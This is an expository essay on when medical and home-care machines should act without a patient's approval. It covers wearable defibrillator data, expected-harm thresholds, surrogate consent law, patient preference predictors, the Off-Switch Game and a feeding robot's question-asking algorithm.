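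Four studies show how often the vest shocked people who needed it and people who did not. One is by Chung and colleagues. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* (Wäßnig, Günther and colleagues, 2016) covers German wearers. The other two are later registries, *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* and *Predictors of ventricular tachyarrhythmia in patients with a wearable cardioverter defibrillator*.

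| Study | Wearers | Received a needed shock | Received a needless shock | Needed shocks as a share of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 3,569 | 59 (1.7%) | 67 (1.9%) | 47% |
| Wäßnig and colleagues | 6,043 | 94 (1.6%) | 26 (0.4%) | 78% |
| *Protected risk stratification* | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) | 83% |
| *Predictors of ventricular tachyarrhythmia* | 1,675 | 44 (2.6%) | 4 (0.2%) | 92% |

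The studies cover different patients and countries, so the improvement down the table may not be due to better software alone. The first two also used the manufacturer's database, and ZOLL employees co-wrote both.

Most needless shocks began with a false detection, often electrical noise from a loose or moving electrode, but they occurred only if the patient did not press the buttons. Chung and colleagues recorded why patients did not press them. About 32% of the time the patient was unconcerned or used the buttons inconsistently, and 26% of the time the patient was asleep. About 10% did not remember their training, another 10% did not remember why they had not pressed, and 4% did not hear the alarm. Patients were physically or mentally unable to respond in only 12% of cases. Silence alone is therefore weak evidence of unconsciousness, so the vest prompts the patient only after detecting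 an abnormal rhythm and never relies on silence by itself.

Asking the patient also prevents many shocks. Wäßnig and colleagues found 242 episodes of VT, in 70 patients, during which the patient held the buttons and the rhythm returned to normal by itself. Some episodes lasted more than eight minutes. One patient described by Chung and colleagues delayed the shock through ten minutes of continuous VT, then allowed it. That shock failed, as did four more on the way to hospital and in the emergency room. Drugs eventually restored a normal rhythm.

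UCSF's *Wearable Defibrillator Lowers Sudden Cardiac Death, But Only When You Wear It* (2018) reports an international trial in which prescribing the vest did not significantly reduce sudden deaths in the 90 days after a heart attack. Deaths were lower among people who wore it as prescribed, but those people may have been healthier or more careful in other ways.

### When silence justifies acting

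With both devices, a patient's silence suggests that they are losing consciousness. The devices respond differently because the likely causes differ. During an endoscopy, the most likely cause is the treatment itself, so giving more of it would make things worse. When the patient's heart is racing, that is the most likely cause, and the treatment can correct it.

The threshold for acting on a doubtful yes can justify both responses if p measures the patient's need instead of her agreement. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the machine to act, given everything it has detected, including the silence. Let H_omit be the harm of doing nothing when the patient needs action, and H_act the harm of acting when she does not. Acting has the lower expected harm if p is greater than a threshold p*:

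p* = H_act / (H_act + H_omit)

SEDASYS acts by limiting the dose. If it does so needlessly, the patient is uncomfortable for a few minutes, but if it fails to do so when she is over-sedated, she could stop breathing. The vest acts by delivering a shock. A needless shock is painful and frightening, but Wäßnig and colleagues linked no deaths to needless shocks except where the heart had already stopped. Withholding a needed shock can be fatal. Both machines therefore have a low threshold for acting.

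The table gives a rough estimate of p for the vest. Even in the oldest study, about 47% of the people it shocked needed the shock. At that probability, withholding the shock would be the better choice only if a needless shock were almost nine-tenths as harmful as an untreated arrhythmia, or more.

For the person on the kitchen floor, suppose a needless call for help does 1 unit of harm and failing to call when the person is badly hurt does 50. These figures are invented. Then p* = 1/(1 + 50), or about 0.02, so the robot should call if there is more than a 2% chance that the person is badly hurt.

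Suppose also that 30% of the people the robot finds on the floor are badly hurt. It asks each person whether they are all right, and 80% of the badly hurt stay silent, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 100 people, 24 are badly hurt and silent (80% of 30), and 7 are silent but not badly hurt (10% of 70). The probability that a silent person is badly hurt is therefore 24/31, or about 0.77. This is far above the threshold, so the robot should call.

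The conclusion holds even if the figures change a lot. If the microphone is dead one time in ten, so that everyone seems silent, p falls from 0.77 to about 0.65. The starting figure of 30% could also be much lower. In this example, silence is eight times as common among the badly hurt as among the others, so it justifies a call as long as at least about one in 400 people on the floor is badly hurt. The rate might be nearly that low for an owner who does yoga on the kitchen floor every morning.

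### How long to wait and how often to ask again

The calculation so far assumes the robot decides only once. In practice it can ask again, which gives someone who was asleep time to wake up but leaves an injured person waiting.

How long a machine can wait depends on how quickly delay does harm. SEDASYS could wait indefinitely, because a patient who stayed silent was safer without a higher dose. The vest can wait only briefly, because mortality rises by 10% for every minute of a cardiac arrest, according to an expert estimate cited in *Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators for the Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death*. On that estimate, the usual 45-second wait raises the risk of death for a patient in VF by about 7.5 percentage points, but it gives a false detection time to clear or an alert patient time to press the button. Reek and colleagues report that doctors can set the time before treatment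 at 60 to 180 seconds for VT, which some people tolerate for minutes, but only 25 to 40 seconds for VF.

A formula for the fall needs two more quantities. Let q be the chance that a person who is not badly hurt, and has been silent so far, will answer the next question. Let d be the extra harm that the delay does to someone who is badly hurt. If the robot will call for help unless it gets an answer, another question is worth asking when

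(1 − p) × q × H_act > p × d

The left side is the expected harm avoided by not making a needless call, and the right side is the expected harm caused by waiting. The formula assumes that badly hurt people who could answer did so the first time, so only people who are not badly hurt answer late.

Suppose each question takes 30 seconds and half of the silent people who are not badly hurt will answer a second question. With p at 0.77, the left side is about 0.11. If the 50 units of harm build up evenly over ten hours, as they might for someone with a broken wrist on a cold floor, the right side is about 0.03 and the robot should ask again. If the harm builds up over one hour, as it might with heavy bleeding, the right side is about 0.32 and the robot should call at once.

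In the slower case, a second silence raises p to about 0.87. The people who are not badly hurt and still have not answered are now mostly deaf or sleeping heavily, so suppose only a fifth would answer a third question. The left side drops to about 0.025 and the right side rises to about 0.036, so the robot should stop asking and call, about a minute after its first question.

Asking the same question twice does not provide two independent pieces of evidence, because someone who has taken out her hearing aids will miss both questions. If the robot applied the original silence rates again after the second question, it would put p at about 0.96 instead of 0.87. The robot would get more information by changing the prompt, for instance by turning on a light or touching her shoulder, as the vest does when it moves from vibration to a siren and then a voice.

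A machine also needs to detect when its action has stopped helping. Once the vest has given its maximum number of shocks, or if it can no longer read the heart's rhythm, it tells bystanders to call for help and perform CPR if the patient does not respond. Chung and colleagues recorded 23 cases in which the heart had stopped altogether, which the vest could not treat, and 17 of those patients died. In these cases, the vest announced that it was disabled and asked for an ambulance.

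### What the formula leaves out

The threshold does not account for what the patient said before she fell silent. Suppose she told the robot last month, clearly and with capacity, that it must never call an ambulance for her. Her silence today still raises the probability that she is badly hurt, but her refusal did not depend on that probability. Increasing H_act to reflect the extra harm an unwanted ambulance would do her does not solve the problem, because a high enough H_omit would still outweigh any refusal. The robot can avoid this by first checking whether a valid refusal covers the situation and using the formula only if none does.

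A refusal made on the spot causes the same difficulty. With the invented figures, a person who answers the robot still has about a 9% chance of being badly hurt, because a fifth of badly hurt people answer. That is above the 2% threshold, so under the formula the robot would call an ambulance for everyone who answers, including those who ask it not to. The content of the answer would change the probability, and a calm account of a dropped earring might bring it below 2%, but the value of asking someone who may answer wrongly needs its own analysis. Even a perfect estimate of the probability would not settle whether the robot may override a refusal.

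The formula also requires every harm to be on one scale. Nobody has measured how many unwanted ambulances are as bad as one death, and people who agree on the medical facts may still choose different numbers. This hardly matters when the person is silent. With p at 0.77, calling is right unless a needless call is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed one, which few people would believe. When the person answers, reasonable disagreement about the harms can change the decision. If a needless call does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to just over 9%, and the robot should no longer call.

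Five may be the more realistic figure, because one needless alarm can affect later emergencies. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* describes ten patients who stopped wearing the vest early, for reasons that included frequent false alarms and discomfort. A patient who stops wearing the vest, or who switches off a robot after it calls a third unnecessary ambulance, loses its protection.

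## Who may approve in the patient's place

When a patient cannot answer, someone else may have to approve what a machine does to her. The law ranks the people who can give this approval and allows others to act without it in an emergency. Both arrangements rely on somebody having time to decide, and nobody does when a device must act within seconds. Researchers have proposed preference predictors, software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, but they disagree about how much weight to give the predictions.

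### The usual order of authority

The patient's earlier instructions come first. Next comes an agent she appointed while she had capacity, then her family, then clinicians acting in her best interests. A court can overrule any of these people, but it usually comes last because it is slow.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the ethical ranking behind this order. Surrogates should follow the treatment preferences the patient expressed, ideally in an advance directive. If she expressed none, they should use her values, past choices and remarks to work out what she would probably want. They should decide by her best interests only if they know nothing about her preferences or she never had capacity. The ethical ranking concerns the grounds for a decision, whereas the legal order ranks the people who make it, so a daughter with full legal authority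 still has to respect her mother's known wishes.

Countries differ in whose decision takes priority. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can make an advance decision to refuse a treatment, which binds clinicians if it is valid and applies to the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. The patient can also appoint an attorney to make health decisions. An advance decision stops being valid if the patient later appoints an attorney with authority over the same treatment. Relatives who are not attorneys cannot consent or refuse on the patient's behalf, but whoever decides must consult them where practicable.

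Most US states direct clinicians to a standard list of relatives if the patient has not appointed anyone to decide for them, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). If a care robot phones a patient's daughter for approval, she may therefore be able to give it in Ohio, while in Leeds the robot may only be able to consult her.

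Many patients leave no instructions, and surrogates do not always follow clear ones. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (National Bureau of Economic Research) summarises a survey experiment in which participants were more likely to recommend overriding a patient's preference if the patient had dementia.

### Acting without approval in an emergency

Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects people who give care or treatment without consent. The carer must take reasonable steps to find out whether the patient has capacity, and must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the act is in her best interests. The law then treats the carer as if the patient had consented. This covers routine care, such as washing and dressing, as well as emergencies. An emergency limits what steps are reasonable, because a paramedic treating heavy bleeding cannot spend an hour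 on a capacity assessment. Anyone who restrains the patient must also reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

Section 5 does not permit treatment that the patient has refused in a valid and applicable advance decision. If the refusal is in doubt and someone is asking the court to resolve it, section 26 allows clinicians to give life-sustaining treatment and prevent a serious deterioration until the court decides.

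*Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is a leading American statement of the emergency exception. The exception applies if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and if the harm from not treating her is imminent and outweighs the harm the treatment might cause. The physician should still try to get a relative's consent, but should treat the patient without it if there is no time. This comparison of harms resembles the threshold formula for acting on a patient's silence, but it applies only if the patient cannot consent, so a physician cannot use it to overrule a patient who understands the treatment and refuses it.

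Both rules depend on a person's judgment, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to a machine acting alone. A robot that calls for help when someone is lying silent on the floor raises fewer legal difficulties than one that starts treatment, because the call brings a person who can examine her and make that judgment. The American exception also lasts only as long as the emergency. An ambulance crew may stop an unconscious woman's bleeding, but if her hip operation can safely wait until morning, the surgeon has time to reach her agent, and the patient may wake up and decide for herself.

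### Approval before the event

The time available often matters more in practice than the legal order, because an agent who is on a plane cannot approve anything.

| Time before serious harm | Who can realistically approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The patient, in advance | A defibrillator shock |
| Minutes | The patient if she can answer, or an agent who picks up the phone; otherwise the emergency exception applies | Calling an ambulance for someone on the floor |
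| Hours | An appointed agent, or family where the law allows; otherwise clinicians acting in her best interests | Surgery for a broken hip |
| Days or longer | Any of these people, or a court if they disagree | Continuing tube feeding after a severe brain injury |

The wearable defibrillator described earlier typically delivers its shock about 45 seconds after a dangerous rhythm begins. A husband might need that long to find his phone, and he would then have to decide whether to approve a shock that could save his wife's life. The patient therefore has to decide beforehand, when she agrees to wear the device and a doctor programs it.

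A do-not-resuscitate decision in a patient's notes has no effect on her implanted defibrillator. If her heart develops a dangerous rhythm as she is dying of cancer, the device will shock her, perhaps repeatedly, unless a clinician has turned off its shock function. The clinician can usually do this without surgery and leave the pacemaker function on. In an emergency, holding a magnet over the device suspends shocks on most models.

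The clinician should ask about the defibrillator separately, because a woman who refuses chest compressions may still want a shock that could restore her heartbeat in seconds. If she wants no resuscitation at all, turning off the shocks is not enough, because an ambulance crew unaware of her decision will start compressions. The device settings and the written instructions must both match her decision.

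A home-care robot could ask for similar approval during setup. Its owner might choose, "If I'm on the floor and don't answer, ring my sister, and if she doesn't pick up, ring an ambulance." This instruction is more useful than a general statement that she values her independence, because it specifies the trigger, the action and the person to contact. A box ticked in the robot's app would not meet English law's requirements for refusing life-sustaining treatment, since nobody witnessed it, but it would still be evidence of her wishes.

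Advance approval also needs a review date and an easy way to withdraw it. A patient who had her defibrillator turned off during a difficult period may later want it back on. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

### How preference predictors work

A preference predictor is meant for patients who left no usable instructions. The best-known version is the population model that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people about their age, sex, religion, health and values, and about what treatment they would want in various medical situations. They would then fit a statistical model to show how treatment preferences vary with these characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, a clinician would enter her characteristics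 and situation, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues described the idea in 2007 with the example of a 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and now pneumonia. They argued that if 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that situation, this is strong evidence that he would too.

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler suggested for the output. It could inform a discussion between clinicians and the surrogate. It could be a "weak default" that takes effect unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The same 70% probability would therefore have very different consequences depending on the role a hospital gave it.

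Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people like her tend to choose. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on hospital records could therefore predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation partly because other patients feared that doctors would give up on them too soon.

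Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a personalised version to meet the objection. It would adapt a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, to one patient. The developers would:

1. Get permission from the patient or, failing that, her surrogate.
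2. Gather her medical records, emails, blog posts and perhaps purchases, along with any answers she gave to questions about treatment.
3. Train the model further on this material, a process called fine-tuning, which makes its output more like her own writing. They could repeat the medical material more often to give it more weight.
4. Describe the medical situation to the model and ask what she would want, how sure she would be, and how far she would want her family involved.

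The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might indicate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, but a personalised model might detect signs in her own writing that she would want it to continue.

### How accurate the predictions are

Nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants at that moment, so researchers ask people with decision-making capacity what they would want in imagined situations. They then test whether a relative or a model can predict those answers.

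Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies, physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

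A surrogate's accuracy in predicting a patient's choice means little without the base rate, the share of people who make each choice. If 90% of people refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts refusal is 90% accurate without using any information about the patient. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Earp and colleagues (2024) describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, but in the coma scenario, a surrogate who was right 68% of the time would do worse than someone who always predicted refusal.

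Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so they had the rule predict a yes when the outlook sounded good and a no when it sounded bad. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average. Because the rule made the same prediction for everyone in a given scenario, its accuracy is the share of patients who agreed with it. Overall, knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no advantage over a good guess about what most people want.

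*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, reports the first test of a machine-learning predictor. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

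The base rate makes this result less impressive. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed 1,469 people aged 58 and over from the Swiss part of the same survey, and 65.2% wanted CPR. The two samples are not identical, but if a similar share wanted CPR in both, predicting that everyone wanted it would have been about 65% accurate. The best model would then be about 5 percentage points more accurate and make roughly one-sixth fewer errors.

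Accuracy also hides which errors a model makes. Let b be the share of people who want CPR, s the share of them whom the model predicts correctly, and t the share of those who refuse CPR whom it predicts correctly. Then

accuracy = b × s + (1 − b) × t

Always predicting yes gives s = 1 and t = 0, so the accuracy equals b. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, of whom 652 want CPR. Models A and B are invented, and both match the best result from the Technical University of Munich.

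| | Always "yes" | Model A (s = 95%) | Model B (s = 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Want CPR, but the model predicts refusal | 0 | 33 | 163 |
| Refuse CPR, but the model predicts they want it | 348 | 261 | 131 |

A hospital that followed Model B's predictions would withhold CPR from about five times as many people who want it as one that followed Model A's. Most people would probably consider this worse than giving unwanted CPR, because patients who survive unwanted CPR can still refuse further treatment. A hospital choosing between models would need to know both error rates and decide how sure a prediction of refusal must be before anyone relies on it.

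In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely not to want CPR. A model trained on these answers may accurately predict a choice that the patient would have changed after a five-minute conversation with a doctor.

There is less evidence for language models. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4 could predict choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so even a high score would not show that GPT-4 can predict a real patient's choice.

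In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) had 15 people try an agent for advance care planning. Its choices matched theirs on more than 80% of resuscitation decisions. The National University of Singapore's project page for *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which cites this work, reports 86.7% agreement for an early prototype. Thirteen matches out of 15 would produce that figure, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If nearly all the participants wanted CPR, even a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence that the agent can predict individual preferences.

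Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital was using patient preference predictors 18 years after they were first proposed. They blame the design. Developers have treated the predictors as automated advance directives that give a few general answers, but doctors in a neurological intensive care unit, for instance, face a series of urgent decisions as the patient's outlook changes.

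### The dispute over personalised predictors

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalised predictors of patient preferences face a dilemma. If the patient's messages and records reveal what she would want, the surrogate can read them directly, so the predictor is unnecessary. If they do not, the language model relies on patterns from its general training, so its answer is no more personal than a population model's. It is also more misleading, because a family may assume that the answer of a model trained on their mother's emails reflects her views.

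Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its prediction would omit when she made the remark, which friend she told and the thoughtful conversation around it. In another version, Alice spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, then privately began to doubt it. The predictor would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often in her messages.

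Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date and source, sorted into those for and against treatment. The next of kin and clinicians would weigh them. She concedes that this exposes more private information, such as an affair mentioned in the same conversation. Sorting the statements also involves more interpretation than it may seem. Her sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, but many donors want every possible treatment while they are alive.

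Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answered similar objections two months before the journal accepted Marchegiani's paper. They argue that critics should compare the predictor with current practice, in which surrogates are often wrong and some patients have no surrogate at all. They regard the predictor's tendency to fall back on general training as a technical problem that better fine-tuning might solve. They accept that nobody can fully verify a prediction for an incapacitated patient, but point out that the same is true of a relative's guess. They propose testing relatives and predictors on the same hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, on people who later lose capacity and recover.

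They also cite a study in which language models used two-hour interviews to predict 1,052 people's answers to a social survey. The models matched participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched 68% of them. Marchegiani adds that the researchers gave the models the interview transcripts directly and did not fine-tune the models, so the study does not test the method that Earp and colleagues proposed.

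The dilemma is strongest where the evidence is a single clear statement or nothing at all, but many patients fall in between. A woman may never have mentioned life support, but her messages may contain hundreds of small signs of how she weighs pain, independence and time with her grandchildren. A good model might combine these signs better than her exhausted son could, which would make it both needed and helpful. Nobody has yet shown that a fine-tuned model can do this, and the team proposing it had not finished testing a full prototype by early 2026.

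The two sides also disagree less about design than their argument suggests. Earp and colleagues (2026) imagine a predictor that supports its conclusion by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. This resembles Marchegiani's search tool, except that a language model can invent a quotation. Software could first retrieve the original passages, then offer a prediction that the family can check against them. If it found no relevant passages, it should give no personalised prediction.

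### Predicting a choice is not approving it

Funer and Hempeler distinguish between a patient's preferences and her decisions. Knowing what she wants does not entitle someone to decide for her, just as knowing exactly how a friend will vote does not entitle someone to cast the friend's vote. An advance directive is evidence of what the patient wants, but it is also a decision she made. A prediction, however accurate, is only evidence, because she never decided that anyone should act on it.

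Some ethicists would nevertheless give predictors authority. Earp and colleagues (2024) mention an argument that software should replace relatives if it proves more accurate and less biased. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants, though those patients were not asking for software to decide. A patient who wanted software to decide could say so in her advance directive, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggest, and the software's role would then rest on her choice as well as its accuracy. In England and Wales, however, she could not appoint a program as her attorney for health decisions, because that attorney must be an adult individual.

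Earp and colleagues (2026) do not ask for such authority. They want use of the predictor to be optional and the human surrogates to remain responsible. One participant quoted by Sim and colleagues wanted the same arrangement, with the AI making an unemotional suggestion and a person deciding. A reviewer of the 2026 defence doubted that use would stay optional in practice, since a surrogate might feel obliged to consult the predictor and staff might be distressed if she did not follow its answer. A "strong default" would increase that pressure, because the surrogate would have to justify not following a numerical prediction.

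The patient's preferences also matter in best-interests decisions, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, so predictions could have a more modest role there. Under the Mental Capacity Act, whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. A prediction could help with this, alongside her prognosis, her pain and what her family knows of her. Its weight should depend on the evidence behind it. A prediction based on a remark she made last month deserves much more weight than one based on her age and postcode.

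Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people write advance directives as into prediction, so that fewer patients need a prediction. Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. The two approaches can be combined, and some commentators suggest using a predictor to draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she can correct and approve it. The Singapore project is moving in this direction with a "patient co-pilot" that shows which of the user's values led to each suggestion. Drafting directives seems the best use for a predictor, because the patient can catch mistakes and her approval makes the draft her own instruction.

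It would also suit machines that have no time to consult anyone. Suppose a home-care robot's predictor estimates an 80% chance that its owner would refuse an ambulance. If she is lying silent on the floor, the robot should still call for help, because the estimate is not a refusal. But if the predictor had produced the same estimate during setup, the robot could have asked her whether it was right.

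## When to ask and when to act without asking

A machine that asks before every action leaves the patient in charge, but it interrupts her, takes time and sometimes gets a wrong answer. Asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the machine's next action enough to justify the patient's effort in giving it. Researchers can calculate the benefit using game theory, and they have measured some of the effort in experiments with feeding robots.

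### What an answer is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what she prefers. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. They wanted to know when such a robot would have a reason to leave the switch working, but the same calculation gives the value of asking a patient a question.

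Suppose a lifting robot could move a woman from her armchair to her bed. There is a 60% chance that she would welcome the move, an outcome worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would hurt her bad shoulder, an outcome worth −20. Leaving her in the chair is worth 0. These figures are invented.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts her without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
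| Leaves her in the chair | | 0 |
| Asks, and her answer is always right | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Asks, and her answer is wrong 20% of the time | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 | 3.2 |
| Asks, and her answer is random | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 | −1 |

If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is zero when e is about 43%. Above that error rate, the robot should leave her where she is, so asking a patient who cannot answer meaningfully is worse than using a good default.

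Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler could hardly judge what was wrong with the driving. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A machine could confuse the two cases, because e includes mistakes in both judgment and transmitting the answer. At the 77% accuracy that du Bois and colleagues reached with imagined movements, asking in the lifting example would still be worth about 2.8. A clear-headed patient with an unreliable channel needs a better channel or a repeated question, while a confused patient needs someone else to answer. Asking a surrogate who is right 68% of the time would still be worth about 1.5.

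The more certain a machine already is, the fewer errors it can tolerate in the answer. Let B be the expected benefit of acting (6 in the example) and L the expected harm (8). Asking beats both acting at once and doing nothing only if

e < min(B, L) / (B + L)

If the chance that she would welcome the lift rises to 95%, B is 9.5 and L is 1, so asking improves the result only if she is wrong less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about what is best has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs. They warn that overconfident estimates make a robot hard to correct and underconfident ones make it ineffective.

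The game's model of human error assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which is optimistic for patients. More generally, asking can help in the model only if people tend to be more likely to approve actions that would benefit them more. A head injury can reverse this tendency, because it makes an ambulance more valuable to the injured woman but may also make her more likely to refuse it.

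Such answers can quickly become useless under the earlier invented figures for the kitchen floor, which count 1 unit of harm for a needless call and 50 for a missed one. Out of every 100 people the robot finds, 69 answer, and six of those are badly hurt. If the other 63 all say "I'm fine" and the robot believes them, it avoids 63 units of harm from needless calls. If one of the six badly hurt people also says it, the missed call does 50 units of harm, so believing the answers is still better than calling for everyone. If two of them say it, the harm is 100, and calling for everyone would be better. A designer therefore needs to know whether more than about one in five badly hurt people who can speak will say they are fine. Like the threshold for silence, these calculations leave out the need for a person's permission and the right to refuse.

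### What a question costs

The off-switch game doesn't account for the burden that asking places on a person. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that burden for a feeding robot that can spear food in six ways, using three fork tilts combined with two rotations. A carrot needs enough force and prongs at right angles to its length, while a soft banana slice needs a tilted fork. When the robot meets an unfamiliar food, it can try one of the six methods or ask the user which to use.

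The robot estimates each method's chance of success, with a margin of error, from a photograph of the food and the results of past attempts. An existing algorithm called LinUCB tries the method with the highest estimate plus margin and never asks. Banerjee and colleagues' version, LinUCB-QG (for "query gap"), first compares the two methods with the highest estimates:

G = (s₂ + m₂) − (s₁ − m₁)

Here s₁ and m₁ are the estimate and margin for the best-looking method, and s₂ and m₂ are those for the runner-up. G is how much better the runner-up would be if both estimates were wrong by their full margins. The robot asks if

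G > w × predicted burden

where w is a scaling factor that the developers tune.

Suppose the best-looking method has an estimated success rate of 0.60 ± 0.15 and the runner-up 0.50 ± 0.20. The best-looking method's rate could be as low as 0.45 and the runner-up's as high as 0.70, so G is 0.25. In Banerjee and colleagues' study of burden, questions scored 0.36 on average among people without mobility limitations. If w is 0.65, the right-hand side is 0.65 × 0.36 = 0.234, which is below G, so the robot asks. Among people with limitations and therapists simulating them, the average was 0.40. That raises the right-hand side to 0.26, which is above G, so the robot acts without asking.

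G does not account for how much harm a failed attempt does. A dropped banana slice hardly matters, but a robot that fetched medicines would need to give more weight to uncertainty about which box to bring.

The burden scores came from an online study of 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. A simulated robot interrupted them every minute or two while they added numbers, transcribed a video or had no other task. It asked them to pick a food's name from a list, draw a box around a piece of food, or explain in their own words why it had failed. After each question they rated how demanding and hurried it was and how hard they had to work. The burden score combines these ratings.

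The gap between 0.36 and 0.40 was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was nearly 0.3. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers asked people without limitations only about mental demand but asked the others about mental or physical demand.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested the real robot with 19 people, 18 without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held a piece of banana, carrot and cantaloupe melon, and the robot had up to three attempts at each. It picked up an average of 2.00 pieces when it never asked, 2.53 with LinUCB-QG and 2.68 when it always asked. With LinUCB-QG, it therefore picked up about 26% more pieces than when it never asked, and burden increased 47% less than when it always asked. In most trials it asked about the banana and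 handled the other two foods by itself.

The volunteers answered by voice and had nothing else to do, so the same questions would probably be more burdensome during a family meal or when answered through an eye tracker. The user with multiple sclerosis rated the burden as low with all three methods. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because the person often asks for help in daily life.

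### When sparing people questions gives them worse help

Banerjee and colleagues also simulated the same robot with burden models fitted to different people's ratings. The test foods were banana and carrot, and the simulated user always knew the best method.

| Robot | Share of foods it asked about | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0.292 |
| LinUCB-QG, burden model from people with limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.336 |
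| LinUCB-QG, burden model from everyone | 67% | 0.503 |
| LinUCB-QG, burden model from people without limitations | 87% | 0.670 |
| Always asks | 100% | 0.727 |

With the burden model for disabled users, the robot did little better than one that never asked. It eventually picked up every piece of food, but needed an average of 3.1 attempts, compared with 1.5 for a robot that always asked. The people who most need a feeding robot would have received the worst service because the software was designed to spare them effort.

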